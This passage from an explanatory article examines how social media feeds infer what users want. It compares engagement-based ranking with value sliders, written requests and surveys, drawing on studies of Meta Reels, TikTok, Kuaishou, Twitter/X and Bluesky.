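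The researchers started from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz, which identifies 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values tend to conflict. GPT-4o, an earlier language model, read each post and scored it from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. The researchers compared the model's scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts. On average, the model's scores differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points, while an individual person's differed by 1.07.

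Each user then has a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and the system sorts posts by a weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Here v is how strongly the post expresses a value and w is how much the user wants to see that value. Suppose a user sets the weight for caring to 1, pleasure to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about nursing a neighbour back to health, rated 5 for caring and 2 for pleasure, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post about a champagne brunch, rated 0 for caring and 6 for pleasure, scores −3. X's ranking formula is also a weighted sum, but it uses predictions of what the user will do instead of judgements of the post.

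On this scale, a post scores 0 for a value if it contradicts the value or has nothing to do with it. A weather forecast and a post mocking a sick neighbour both score 0 for caring, so a user who asks for more caring does not push cruel posts below neutral ones.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments with American users of X. In the first, in March 2025, 141 people installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own For You feeds, and answered a 57-question survey about their values. In each of four rounds, they saw two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts side by side. X's algorithm had ordered one. For the other, the researchers ranked the same pool of about 270 posts by a value the person had rated highly, a different one each round. They then asked which feed contained more content reflecting that value.

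Participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of rounds, where guessing would give 50%. About 37% got all four rounds right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but feeds ranked by avoiding upsetting other people only 47% of the time, no better than chance.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feed change. Some could move only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and others all nineteen. Participants then had to identify their own feed in four new pairs. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Recognition did not fall significantly further as people moved more sliders. The researchers also repeated the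 one-slider and nineteen-slider versions with a random shuffle in place of X's ordering and got similar results, so people were not just recognising X's usual feed.

These results show that the controls change the feed in ways people can see, but that it is hard to predict what a setting will do. People who had designed a feed with several sliders failed to recognise it a few minutes later in almost four rounds out of ten. The pool of posts may be part of the reason, since a feed cannot show more posts about achievement if the pool has none. X's engagement ranking had also chosen every post in the pool. A platform could follow the weights more closely if it applied them earlier, when it searches for candidate posts.

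The 47 people with access to all nineteen sliders generally set them in line with their survey answers, though the average correlation was moderate (0.39). The resulting order of posts was almost unrelated to X's, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues infer that current algorithms do not reflect the values people want to see in their feeds.

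That goes further than the evidence, because the researchers asked participants which feed matched their values or settings, not which one they would rather read. Someone can correctly identify a feed of earnest posts about responsibility as matching their values and still prefer to read jokes. Each person took part in only one session, and the researchers call for a longer study of whether people would choose such feeds over engagement-based ones.

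They see written requests as a promising way to go beyond sliders. A user might want caring and the safety of society to count only in posts about politics, and a fixed weight for each value cannot express that condition.

### When people cannot say what they want

The defenders' point that people cannot describe all their tastes applies to written requests too. Requests work best for things people are sure about, such as a sport they love or a celebrity they never want to see again, but they cannot request a kind of music they have never heard of.

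This is a strong objection to a feed that uses only requests, but Meta's tools do not rely on requests alone. The results with reviews suggest that text and behaviour each supply information the other lacks. Follow-up questions also make the task easier, because saying what is wrong with the post on the screen takes much less self-knowledge than describing an ideal feed.

Even a clear request can be interpreted in different ways. Meta's separate setting for political content covers governments, elections and some social issues, but a user who writes "less politics" may mean party quarrels and still want to know about a change to disability benefits. The language model has to infer which posts to leave out, and a user who never sees those posts will not know if it left out the wrong ones.

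### When people get what they asked for

The other objection is that a feed can follow its user's instructions and still serve them badly. A voter who is furious after a November election might tell the feed to show no politics at all, then miss the news in spring that the council plans to close the local school. A friend who had been told the same thing would still have mentioned the school.

Requests can also be impulsive. The guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example might have asked for the second bowl of chips, and a host who just did as asked would also have refilled it. People usually choose which accounts to follow in a calm moment, but Facebook has put its new controls in a menu on every post, so they will often write requests in the middle of a session. That timing is convenient for correcting a bad recommendation but less suited to deciding how they want to spend their evenings.

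A written request is a kind of behaviour, so the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described applies to it too. A user who types "Show me more celebrity gossip" at midnight may be expressing a considered preference or having a lapse, and it is impossible to tell which from the words alone.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise the related worry that people might use such controls to see only posts that reinforce their views. They suggest that a platform could limit how far anyone can turn a value up or down compared with the rest of the population. This would protect people from some of their own requests, but the platform would again decide which requests to honour.

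Expiry dates are a milder safeguard. If the voter's ban on politics lapses after seven days, it will end long before the council discusses the school. But a time limit makes every request temporary. Someone who has thought hard about it and wants less outrage for good would have to ask again every week, while the feed would keep responding automatically to the behaviour that brings the outrage back.

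## How well engagement predicts the interest people report

A platform can check its inferences by recording what someone does with a video and then asking whether the video interested them. Large platforms have run such surveys for years. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) describes tests in which the company asked people which posts they found inspiring and whether they wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking, sport or politics. Companies seldom publish how well their predictions match the answers, but Meta did so for Facebook Reels in January 2026.

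### The Reels survey

Every day Meta chooses some viewing sessions at random and shows one question in the video feed: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Thousands of viewers a day answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights their answers because some people are more likely than others to see the survey or respond to it. Lv and colleagues describe the work in a 2025 conference paper, *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback*.

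Meta converted the five-point answers to yes or no, partly to reduce noise. It used the answers to test its previous rule of thumb for inferring people's interests, and to train and test a new model called User True Interest Survey (UTIS).

| Measure | What it means | Earlier rule | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the videos flagged as matches, the share that viewers said were matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
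| Recall | Of the videos that viewers said were matches, the share flagged | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Of all the videos, the share classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The new model's precision was about 15 percentage points higher than the earlier rule's, and its accuracy was 12 points higher. Social Media Today reported that alignment with people's true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but that compares the earlier rule's precision with the new model's accuracy.

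### The same figures per 1,000 videos

Meta's post does not give the counts behind these percentages, but the percentages are enough to work out counts per 1,000 videos. If viewers said that m of every 1,000 videos matched their interests, a recall of 45.4% means the earlier rule found 0.454m of these and missed 0.546m. Its precision of 48.3% means it flagged 0.454m ÷ 0.483 = 0.94m videos, about 0.486m of them wrongly. Together, the misses and wrong flags make roughly 1.03m mistakes. An accuracy of 59.5% means 405 mistakes per 1,000 videos, so m is about 392. The new model's percentages give 394, which suggests that Meta tested both on the same answers or very similar ones.

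| Per 1,000 surveyed videos (rounded) | Earlier rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches it flagged | 180 | 260 |
| Matches it missed | 210 | 130 |
| Other videos it wrongly flagged | 190 | 150 |
| Other videos it rightly left alone | 420 | 460 |

The earlier rule flagged about 370 videos, 180 of them correctly. The new model flagged about 410, 260 of them correctly.

Only about 390 of the 1,000 videos matched, so answering "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. But it would never find a video that anyone was interested in, so flagging at random is a more useful comparison. The earlier rule flagged 370 videos and found only 35 more matches than the roughly 145 expected by chance. The new model flagged 410 and found 100 more matches than the roughly 160 expected by chance.

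In the workshop report by Cunningham and colleagues, one platform said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The counts above imply a correlation of about 0.14 for the earlier Reels rule and 0.41 for the new model. The comparison is rough, because the surveys differed and the Reels figures treat every prediction as a yes or no. Even a correlation of 0.41 leaves a lot unexplained, though some of this must be noise in the answers, since a person who gives a video a 3 today might give it a 4 tomorrow.

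### Why both sides can claim the result

The rule of thumb's precision of 48.3% was better than a coin toss, which would have had a precision of about 39% here. But the figure describes only that rule, whereas the system that ranks Reels combines many separate predictions. A better test of engagement would take the system's own predictions, such as how long each person would watch, and check how well they alone sorted the surveyed videos by interest. Meta's post does not include such a test.

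The share of matches is more informative about the feed, because the ranking system had already chosen the videos people were asked about. If Meta's test data are typical, viewers rated about six in ten of those videos below the cutoff for a match. How bad that is depends on where Meta set the cutoff on the five-point scale, which it does not say in the post. If a middling answer counted as "no", people may have quite liked many of the six in ten.

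The new model's design gives some support to inferring interest from behaviour. The model is a small layer on top of the main ranking model, and it uses that model's predictions of engagement, along with further information about the user's behaviour and the video. It does not need an answer from the person whose feed it is ranking. Much of the information that raised precision from 48.3% to 63.2% was therefore already in users' behaviour.

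But Meta needed the survey answers to learn how to interpret the log. Suppose two people are both likely to watch a video to the end, but only one is likely to follow its creator. Survey answers might show that finishing and following together usually go with interest, while finishing alone often does not. The system had both predictions before the survey, but the log did not show which combination meant interest. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect this, since the answers add the assumption, from outside the log, that people's reports of their interests are roughly true.

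The defenders can also cite Meta's own research on what people mean by interest, which found that a good match involves more than the topic and can depend on the sound, production style, mood and the viewer's reason for watching. Few users would think to list those in a settings menu, but they can rate a video from 1 to 5 without knowing why it suits them.

### What changed in the feed

Meta uses the new model at two stages. In the final ranking, the formula that orders the videos includes the model's prediction. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. At the earlier stage of finding candidate videos, Meta uses the predictions to revise its profile of each user's interests and to train the models that search for candidates, so that the candidates are more suitable.

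In an online test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If these changes are relative, as such figures usually are, the share of videos rated highly would rise from 39% to about 41% in a feed that started at that level. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also says the feed showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones.

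In this case, reported interest and engagement moved in the same direction, so the two don't always diverge. But Meta was looking for changes it could launch, and it might never have blogged about one that raised ratings while cutting engagement. The survey also covers only interests, which are part of what people want on reflection. Someone who follows celebrity divorces can truthfully say that a divorce story matches their interests "a great deal" and still regret the time they spent on it.

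### From a few answers to every user

Most people never answer a survey, so platforms train models to predict how they would have answered. Facebook developed a version of this for its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, and Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes how its engineers learned as much as they could from the few button presses they had.

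Like X, Meta has one network that produces a vector for each user and another that produces one for each post. The engineers first trained both networks on plentiful data, such as likes and shares, then adjusted them using the much rarer button presses. The vectors already placed people with similar tastes close together, so a modest number of presses was enough for the model to learn which kinds of people wanted less of which kinds of post. The engineers could then apply the model to users who had never pressed the buttons, based on their other activity.

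Meta also had to change what counted as a "no". Models of likes usually treat a like as a yes and the absence of a like as a no. If people press "Show more" on one post in a thousand, a model trained this way would predict a chance of around 0.001 for nearly every post, which is too small to affect a ranking much. Meta instead trained the model only on posts where somebody had pressed a button, with "Show more" as the yes and "Show less" as the no. The model now estimates which button a person would press if they had to press one. This gives a usable score for every user and post, but for people who never press either button, the score predicts a choice they have shown no interest in making.

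YouTube also predicts missing answers. In a 2021 post, the company described valued watchtime, which counts time spent on a video only if the viewer gives it four or five stars out of five. YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. It checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data, but did not publish the results. YouTube also does not base recommendations on satisfaction alone. For example, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend it.

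### When almost nobody answers

The most precise published figures on how few survey answers platforms collect come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

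If a ranking model trained on everything at once, the behavioural data would drown out so few answers. The Kuaishou team therefore kept the two apart:

1. They added a small set of extra parameters that only survey answers can change. The main ranking model uses what these parameters have learnt, but training on behaviour cannot overwrite it.
2. A separate branch of the network learns to predict which of two videos a user would call satisfying. Its errors cannot alter the core of the main model, so a handful of odd answers will not upset the whole feed.
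3. For pairs of videos where the survey favours one, a further step in training pushes the main model to rank that one further ahead, with the separate branch as its reference point.

The platform then ranks videos with the main model alone. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the service and 0.53% in another, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13% respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent. These gains are much smaller than those on Reels, though the two companies asked different questions and started from different systems.

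The team checked the survey's validity by comparing answers with behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video had also engaged with it more than they did on average, and dissatisfied people had engaged less. This supports the survey, but it also means that ordinary engagement was already a fair guide to satisfaction. A survey is worth running for the cases where people's answers and their engagement disagree. Kuaishou's survey will miss some of these because it appears only after a person has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who skip a video before then can't report that they were glad to skip it.

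A survey can also mislead because of who answers it. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok handles this. TikTok runs two surveys in the For You feed, one asking whether people liked a video and one asking whether the video was suitable for TikTok. One model predicts the answers, and TikTok adds these predictions to the ranking score. Another model predicts the probability that a person will answer, largely from how often they have answered before. TikTok weights each answer by 1 divided by that probability.

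In an invented example, a platform surveys 1,000 keen users, 10% of whom answer, and 1,000 reluctant users, 1% of whom answer. Of the keen users, 60% like their videos, compared with 40% of the reluctant users, so the true average is 50%. The platform receives 100 answers from keen users, 60 of them positive, and 10 from reluctant users, 4 of them positive. Without weights, the average is 64 out of 110, or 58%. Counting each keen user's answer as 10 and each reluctant user's as 100 corrects the average to 50%.

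The correction works only if the reluctant people who do answer resemble those who don't. In the example, ten people represent a thousand, so one unusual reply can change the result substantially. After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and answers that a video was inappropriate by 2.06%.

Surveys have an advantage over buttons because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, a platform can show a survey to a random sample of people, whereas a small group of enthusiasts may account for most of the presses on a button. Random sampling also makes surveys harder to manipulate, since an organised group that can press "report" thousands of times cannot choose to receive the survey.

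### The answer depends on the question

Five of the seven platforms at that workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts, and their staff had found the answers very sensitive to wording. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Questions can also set too low a bar. Most people will agree that a video was worth their time, so it is hard to get answers below four out of five. YouTube once dealt with this by offering a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", where most of the options were kinds of praise.

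Some platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality, which means they had decided what a good post was before asking users. According to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three survey questions at Meta in *Retentive Relevance*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked people in 18 countries about videos that had just appeared in their feeds, including ones they had skipped. They collected about 59,000 answers on how closely the video matched the person's interests, 76,000 on whether it was worth their time, and 64,000 to a new question on how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it.

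The researchers then trained a model to predict whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. Its inputs were 28 days of the person's activity, their activity that day and their response to the video. The researchers added the survey answers to these inputs one question at a time.

| What the model had | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
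| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Also "Would you return for more like this?" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Also "Was it worth your time?" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Also "Does it match your interests?" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. Its answers were also only weakly related to likes, shares and other individual signals of engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that people's stated intentions contain information that behaviour does not fully capture.

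That seems right for any one signal, but the researchers then predicted the answers from a combination of signals, including the platform's existing predictions of behaviour. They left out neutral answers, which made the task easier. When the model gave a video a probability above 0.76, about 80% of people said they were likely to return for more. When the probability was below 0.38, about 60% said they were unlikely to. Meta boosts videos above 0.76 by a fixed amount, lowers videos below 0.38 by more the further they fall below it, and leaves the rest unchanged. By the same figures, about 40% of the videos it lowers would not have got a negative answer.

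In a 14-day test, presses on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reported content fell by 1.36%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as the gain. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither this test nor the next-day predictions establish that users benefit in the long run.

The new question predicts return visits well because it asks about return visits. If asked over the empty bowl how likely they were to come back for more chips, the guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example might well have said "very likely" and been correct. The interest question comes closer to what a user might care about, but it added almost nothing to the forecast. A company that judged surveys by how well they predicted retention would therefore drop the interest question, however well it measured interest.

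Broader questions are even harder to use. The workshop's participants agreed that most changes to a ranking do not shift overall satisfaction with a platform enough to detect. Facebook's large change in 2018, meant to favour meaningful interactions between people, raised the number giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on their general well-being.

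### Checking the inference with the person

A platform can show people an interest it has inferred and ask whether it is right, instead of asking about one video. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey that did this with thousands of American users of a video platform. The researchers grouped each person's recent viewing into clusters of similar videos and had a language model describe the interest behind each cluster. They showed each person three videos from one cluster and, if the person remembered watching them, showed the description.

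Satisfaction was high, which is good evidence that watch histories contain interests people recognise as their own. But participants had first confirmed that they remembered the videos, so the test left out anything they had watched too absently to recall. People were dissatisfied mostly because the system had missed a main interest, given too much weight to a few stray viewings, kept an interest they had dropped or repeated itself. A user could correct most of these errors in seconds, though more watching might also correct some.

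On MovieLens, a site where people rate films and get recommendations, researchers asked members how much they expected to like particular films they had not seen, then compared their answers with the ratings they later gave. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that members' expectations predicted their ratings better than the site's recommender did. The expectations were also more accurate than models trained on tens of millions of ratings and updated with each member's latest ones. Combining the expectations with the systems' predictions was more accurate than using the systems' predictions alone.

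This may be partly because people who have said they expect to love a film are slower to admit that they didn't. Films also suit the method unusually well, because people often know the director, the cast and their friends' opinions before they choose one.

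## What audits of Twitter and X found

A platform surveys its users about posts that its own ranking has already chosen, so it can't tell from the answers whether those users would have been just as happy with a simpler feed. Outside researchers can test this by collecting two versions of one person's feed and asking that person about both. Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, suits this method because its users can choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one.

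### Two feeds for the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report an audit of 806 American Twitter users, run over 17 days in February 2023. They recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 pairs of feeds in total.

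Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts from their ranked home page, while hiding the page so that they couldn't read the posts in advance. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten latest posts from the accounts that person followed. They left out adverts and private posts. The two feeds had 2.35 posts in common on average, so each person had about 18 different posts to rate. The survey mixed the two feeds together in random order.

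For every post, participants rated how angry, anxious, sad or happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If they thought a post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it left them feeling better or worse about people on the left and right. They also said whether they wanted to be shown posts like each post they rated, answering yes, no or indifferent.

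Milli and colleagues give the differences between the feeds in standard deviations, which here measure how much the results for chronological feeds varied from person to person. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
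| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

The 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues found that 62% of the political posts in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds. Hostility to the other side appeared in 44% of political posts in the ranked feeds and 37% in the chronological feeds. These figures are based on readers' judgements, but GPT-4's ratings of the same posts showed a similar pattern.

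The ranked feed left readers slightly more angry, sad and anxious, but also slightly happier. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that Twitter had tested which rankings bring people back.

### What people said they wanted

The last two rows of the table matter most for whether engagement reveals what people want. The preprint gives the answers behind them.

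| "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" | All posts, chronological | All posts, ranked | Political posts, chronological | Political posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Across all posts, the ranked feed showed slightly more that readers wanted than the chronological feed did, about one extra in every 45. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues therefore conclude that the ranking matches people's behaviour more closely than their stated preferences.

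The overall result favours inference from behaviour more than it may seem to. Accounts that users followed wrote 69% of the posts in their chronological feeds (the rest presumably reached them through reposts) and only 57% of those in their ranked feeds. The algorithm added more posts by strangers, and users wanted the resulting mix slightly more than posts from the accounts they had picked. The extra time they spent on the site could also have an innocent cause, since a ranked feed can show far more posts than a list of followed accounts.

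The ranking did worse on political posts, raising the share that people did not want from 16% to 22%. The averages in the preprint imply that between a fifth and a quarter of all posts were political. If so, the ranking must have raised the share of wanted posts among the rest from about 63% to about 68%. This suggests that engagement predicted people's taste in jokes, games and sport fairly well, but was a poor guide to which political posts they wanted.

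Anger is one possible reason. People may reply to an infuriating post or linger on it without wanting to see another, as the two-self model would predict. But the ranked feed also doubled the share of political posts that leaned right among those shown to left-leaning participants, from 8% to 16%. Some of the extra unwanted posts may have been unwelcome because they came from the other side, even if they were politely worded.

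*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking gave far-left participants about 22% more posts from far-left accounts they followed, though with only 51 such participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. Both this result and that of Milli and colleagues could be right, despite the apparent contradiction. The 22% figure covers only accounts people already followed, while Milli and colleagues also counted posts by strangers, which could have come disproportionately from the other side.

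The ranking may also have depended on factors other than predicted engagement. Posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about 8% of all posts there, but only 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had altered its code to spread Musk's posts more widely, which Musk denied. If the allegation was right, the audit measured the combined effects of engagement-based ranking and the boost to Musk's posts.

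### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the survey answers. They gave each post 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and nobody used the resulting feed.

This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the one ranked by Twitter. Its posts were less partisan and less often hostile to the other side. These results seem to support the hope that asking people what they want would produce a calmer feed.

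Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The alternative feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about either side.

The small size of the pool helps to explain this. People said yes to nearly two thirds of posts, so a typical reader approved of about 11 of the 18 available. Re-ranking therefore did little more than remove the posts the reader had rejected or felt indifferent about, then choose almost at random among the rest. Twitter could have drawn on a far larger pool. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but the pool may have contained few of these because Twitter's engagement ranking had selected half of it.

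Because there were so many ties, the researchers could also test a variation that broke them in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side, and by design it satisfied their stated preferences equally well. The readers had not asked for this rule; the researchers chose it because they thought it would be better for political discussion.

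The result may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own group by race or religion. In that research, engagement-based ranking showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race or religion mostly without thinking, but may still prefer their own political side when they do think about it.

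This third feed used each reader's actual answer about each post. A platform would nearly always have to predict those answers, so a real feed built this way would make many more mistakes.

### Which values X promotes

People can also say what they value in life without judging particular posts. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' stated values with the posts X selected for them. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how important they found the 19 basic values in Schwartz's theory. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on human ratings scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

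The researchers took posts from the accounts each person followed and estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion into the For You feed. X was more likely to promote posts that expressed the values of following rules, the security of society or tradition. It was less likely to promote posts that expressed caring, dependability, concern for all people or protecting nature.

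Epstein and colleagues used rank correlations to compare these patterns with people's own values. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the 19 values in the same order and −1 when one list is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
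| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts whose posts moderately matched their values. X's ranking ran slightly counter to those values, averaging −0.15 across all participants. A second, preregistered study found the same gap between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

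A negative figure means that the ranking moved the mix of posts away from people's values, not that their feeds opposed those values. Suppose somebody cares more about kindness than tradition, and the accounts they follow publish 30 posts about kindness and 10 about tradition. If X shows them 15 of the kindness posts (half) and 8 of the tradition posts (four fifths), its ranking has favoured tradition, but the feed still contains more posts about kindness.

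The researchers estimated X's promotion of each value across participants, so the figures seem to compare each person's values with the general tendency of X's ranking. They show that this tendency suits some people less well than others, but not that X learnt what a particular Democrat cares about and then supplied the opposite.

Participants were not very good at noticing any of this. When asked which values they thought X promoted, they described a ranking somewhat closer to their own values than the real one was, though Democrats correctly perceived a worse match than Republicans did. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a whole feed by asking users about it, because users can be wrong about what a ranking does even when they are clear about what they value.

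### Likes, reposts and replies

The bottom three rows of the table suggest why a system that learns from engagement might promote posts that don't match people's values. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies didn't go to such posts, probably because people often reply to argue. If X treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that provoke such replies.

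Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X may have given them far more influence than that. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. By August 2026, the ratio in X's released weights was 10 to 1.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data covers one day and contains 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the researchers had about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results only fit the explanation and that an experiment is still needed to test it.

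The gap between the parties could also arise more simply, if X promotes posts about rules and tradition to everybody and Democrats rank those values lower. Democrats would then get the worse match even if they never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across X also fitted Republicans' values better. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

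Most of the engagement in the study was with posts that matched people's values, so Stanford University's news article about it, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the finding when it reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This makes the finding more useful, because it suggests that a platform could still rely on behaviour and improve its inferences by interpreting replies differently.

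X appears to have tried something similar. After the study came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts designed to provoke). He said X had recently made a predicted reply count 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier's account is right, replies were informative but X had been misreading them, because replies to strangers are more likely to be quarrels than replies to friends, which are usually conversation.

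### Eight weeks on a different feed

William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago changed what people saw in daily life, which neither audit did, in an experiment with custom feeds on Bluesky. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by engagement, in imitation of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers called diversified, reduced the influence of the small group of extreme users who post the most.

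The engagement-based feed amplified toxic posts, political posts and expressions of moral outrage compared with the chronological feed. The largest increases, in outrage and political content, were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. For political posts alone, the increase after the election was 57.3%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school. People on the engagement-based feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party than it was.

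The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed throughout the experiment. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is some evidence that people can be happier with a feed that doesn't maximise engagement.

Northwestern has published two different descriptions of how the feed worked. Its news article says the feed was designed to lower the probability of toxic posts, while Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no decisions about content and only turned down the loudest accounts. The drop in toxicity is more surprising if Brady's description is right, because it would mean that a feed can become much calmer without anyone defining what counts as toxic.

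The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic posts, so participants' own behaviour is unlikely to be the reason they saw more toxic posts. A small group of enthusiasts supplied most of the reactions to those posts, and the feed showed them to everybody because of those reactions. The feed failed to infer what individuals wanted, but this had little to do with their own impulses. A feed that relied more on each person's behaviour and less on popularity might have avoided some of this.

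A larger experiment had less encouraging results for users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, starting before the same election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' ranking. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also ranked toxic posts lower. Two others replaced some political posts, either with ones that broke party stereotypes or with ones that supporters of both parties were likely to value. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

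Together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change.

So a feed that is better for politics can be slightly less pleasant to use, and people may spend more time on a platform without reporting a better experience. The changes were tiny and affected only what people saw on a computer, not in the mobile apps. Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat less hostility as proof that people are getting what they want. For all five rankings and for Brady's diversified feed, the researchers decided what would make a better feed, as the platforms' engineers do, without asking users what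 they would like to see.

### Limits of comparing feeds

The survey by Milli and colleagues treated a feed as the sum of its posts. But someone may want posts about a war without wanting nine in a row, or may want a silly video only after something grim. X's rules for spreading out authors and adding variety exist for such reasons, and ratings of single posts can't show whether those rules work. Participants were also paid $10 to answer questions about 18 posts for half an hour, so they may have judged posts more carefully than they would in everyday use, or less carefully by the end. The Bluesky experiment avoided these problems by asking people about a feed they had used for weeks, but it could not show which posts they had liked.

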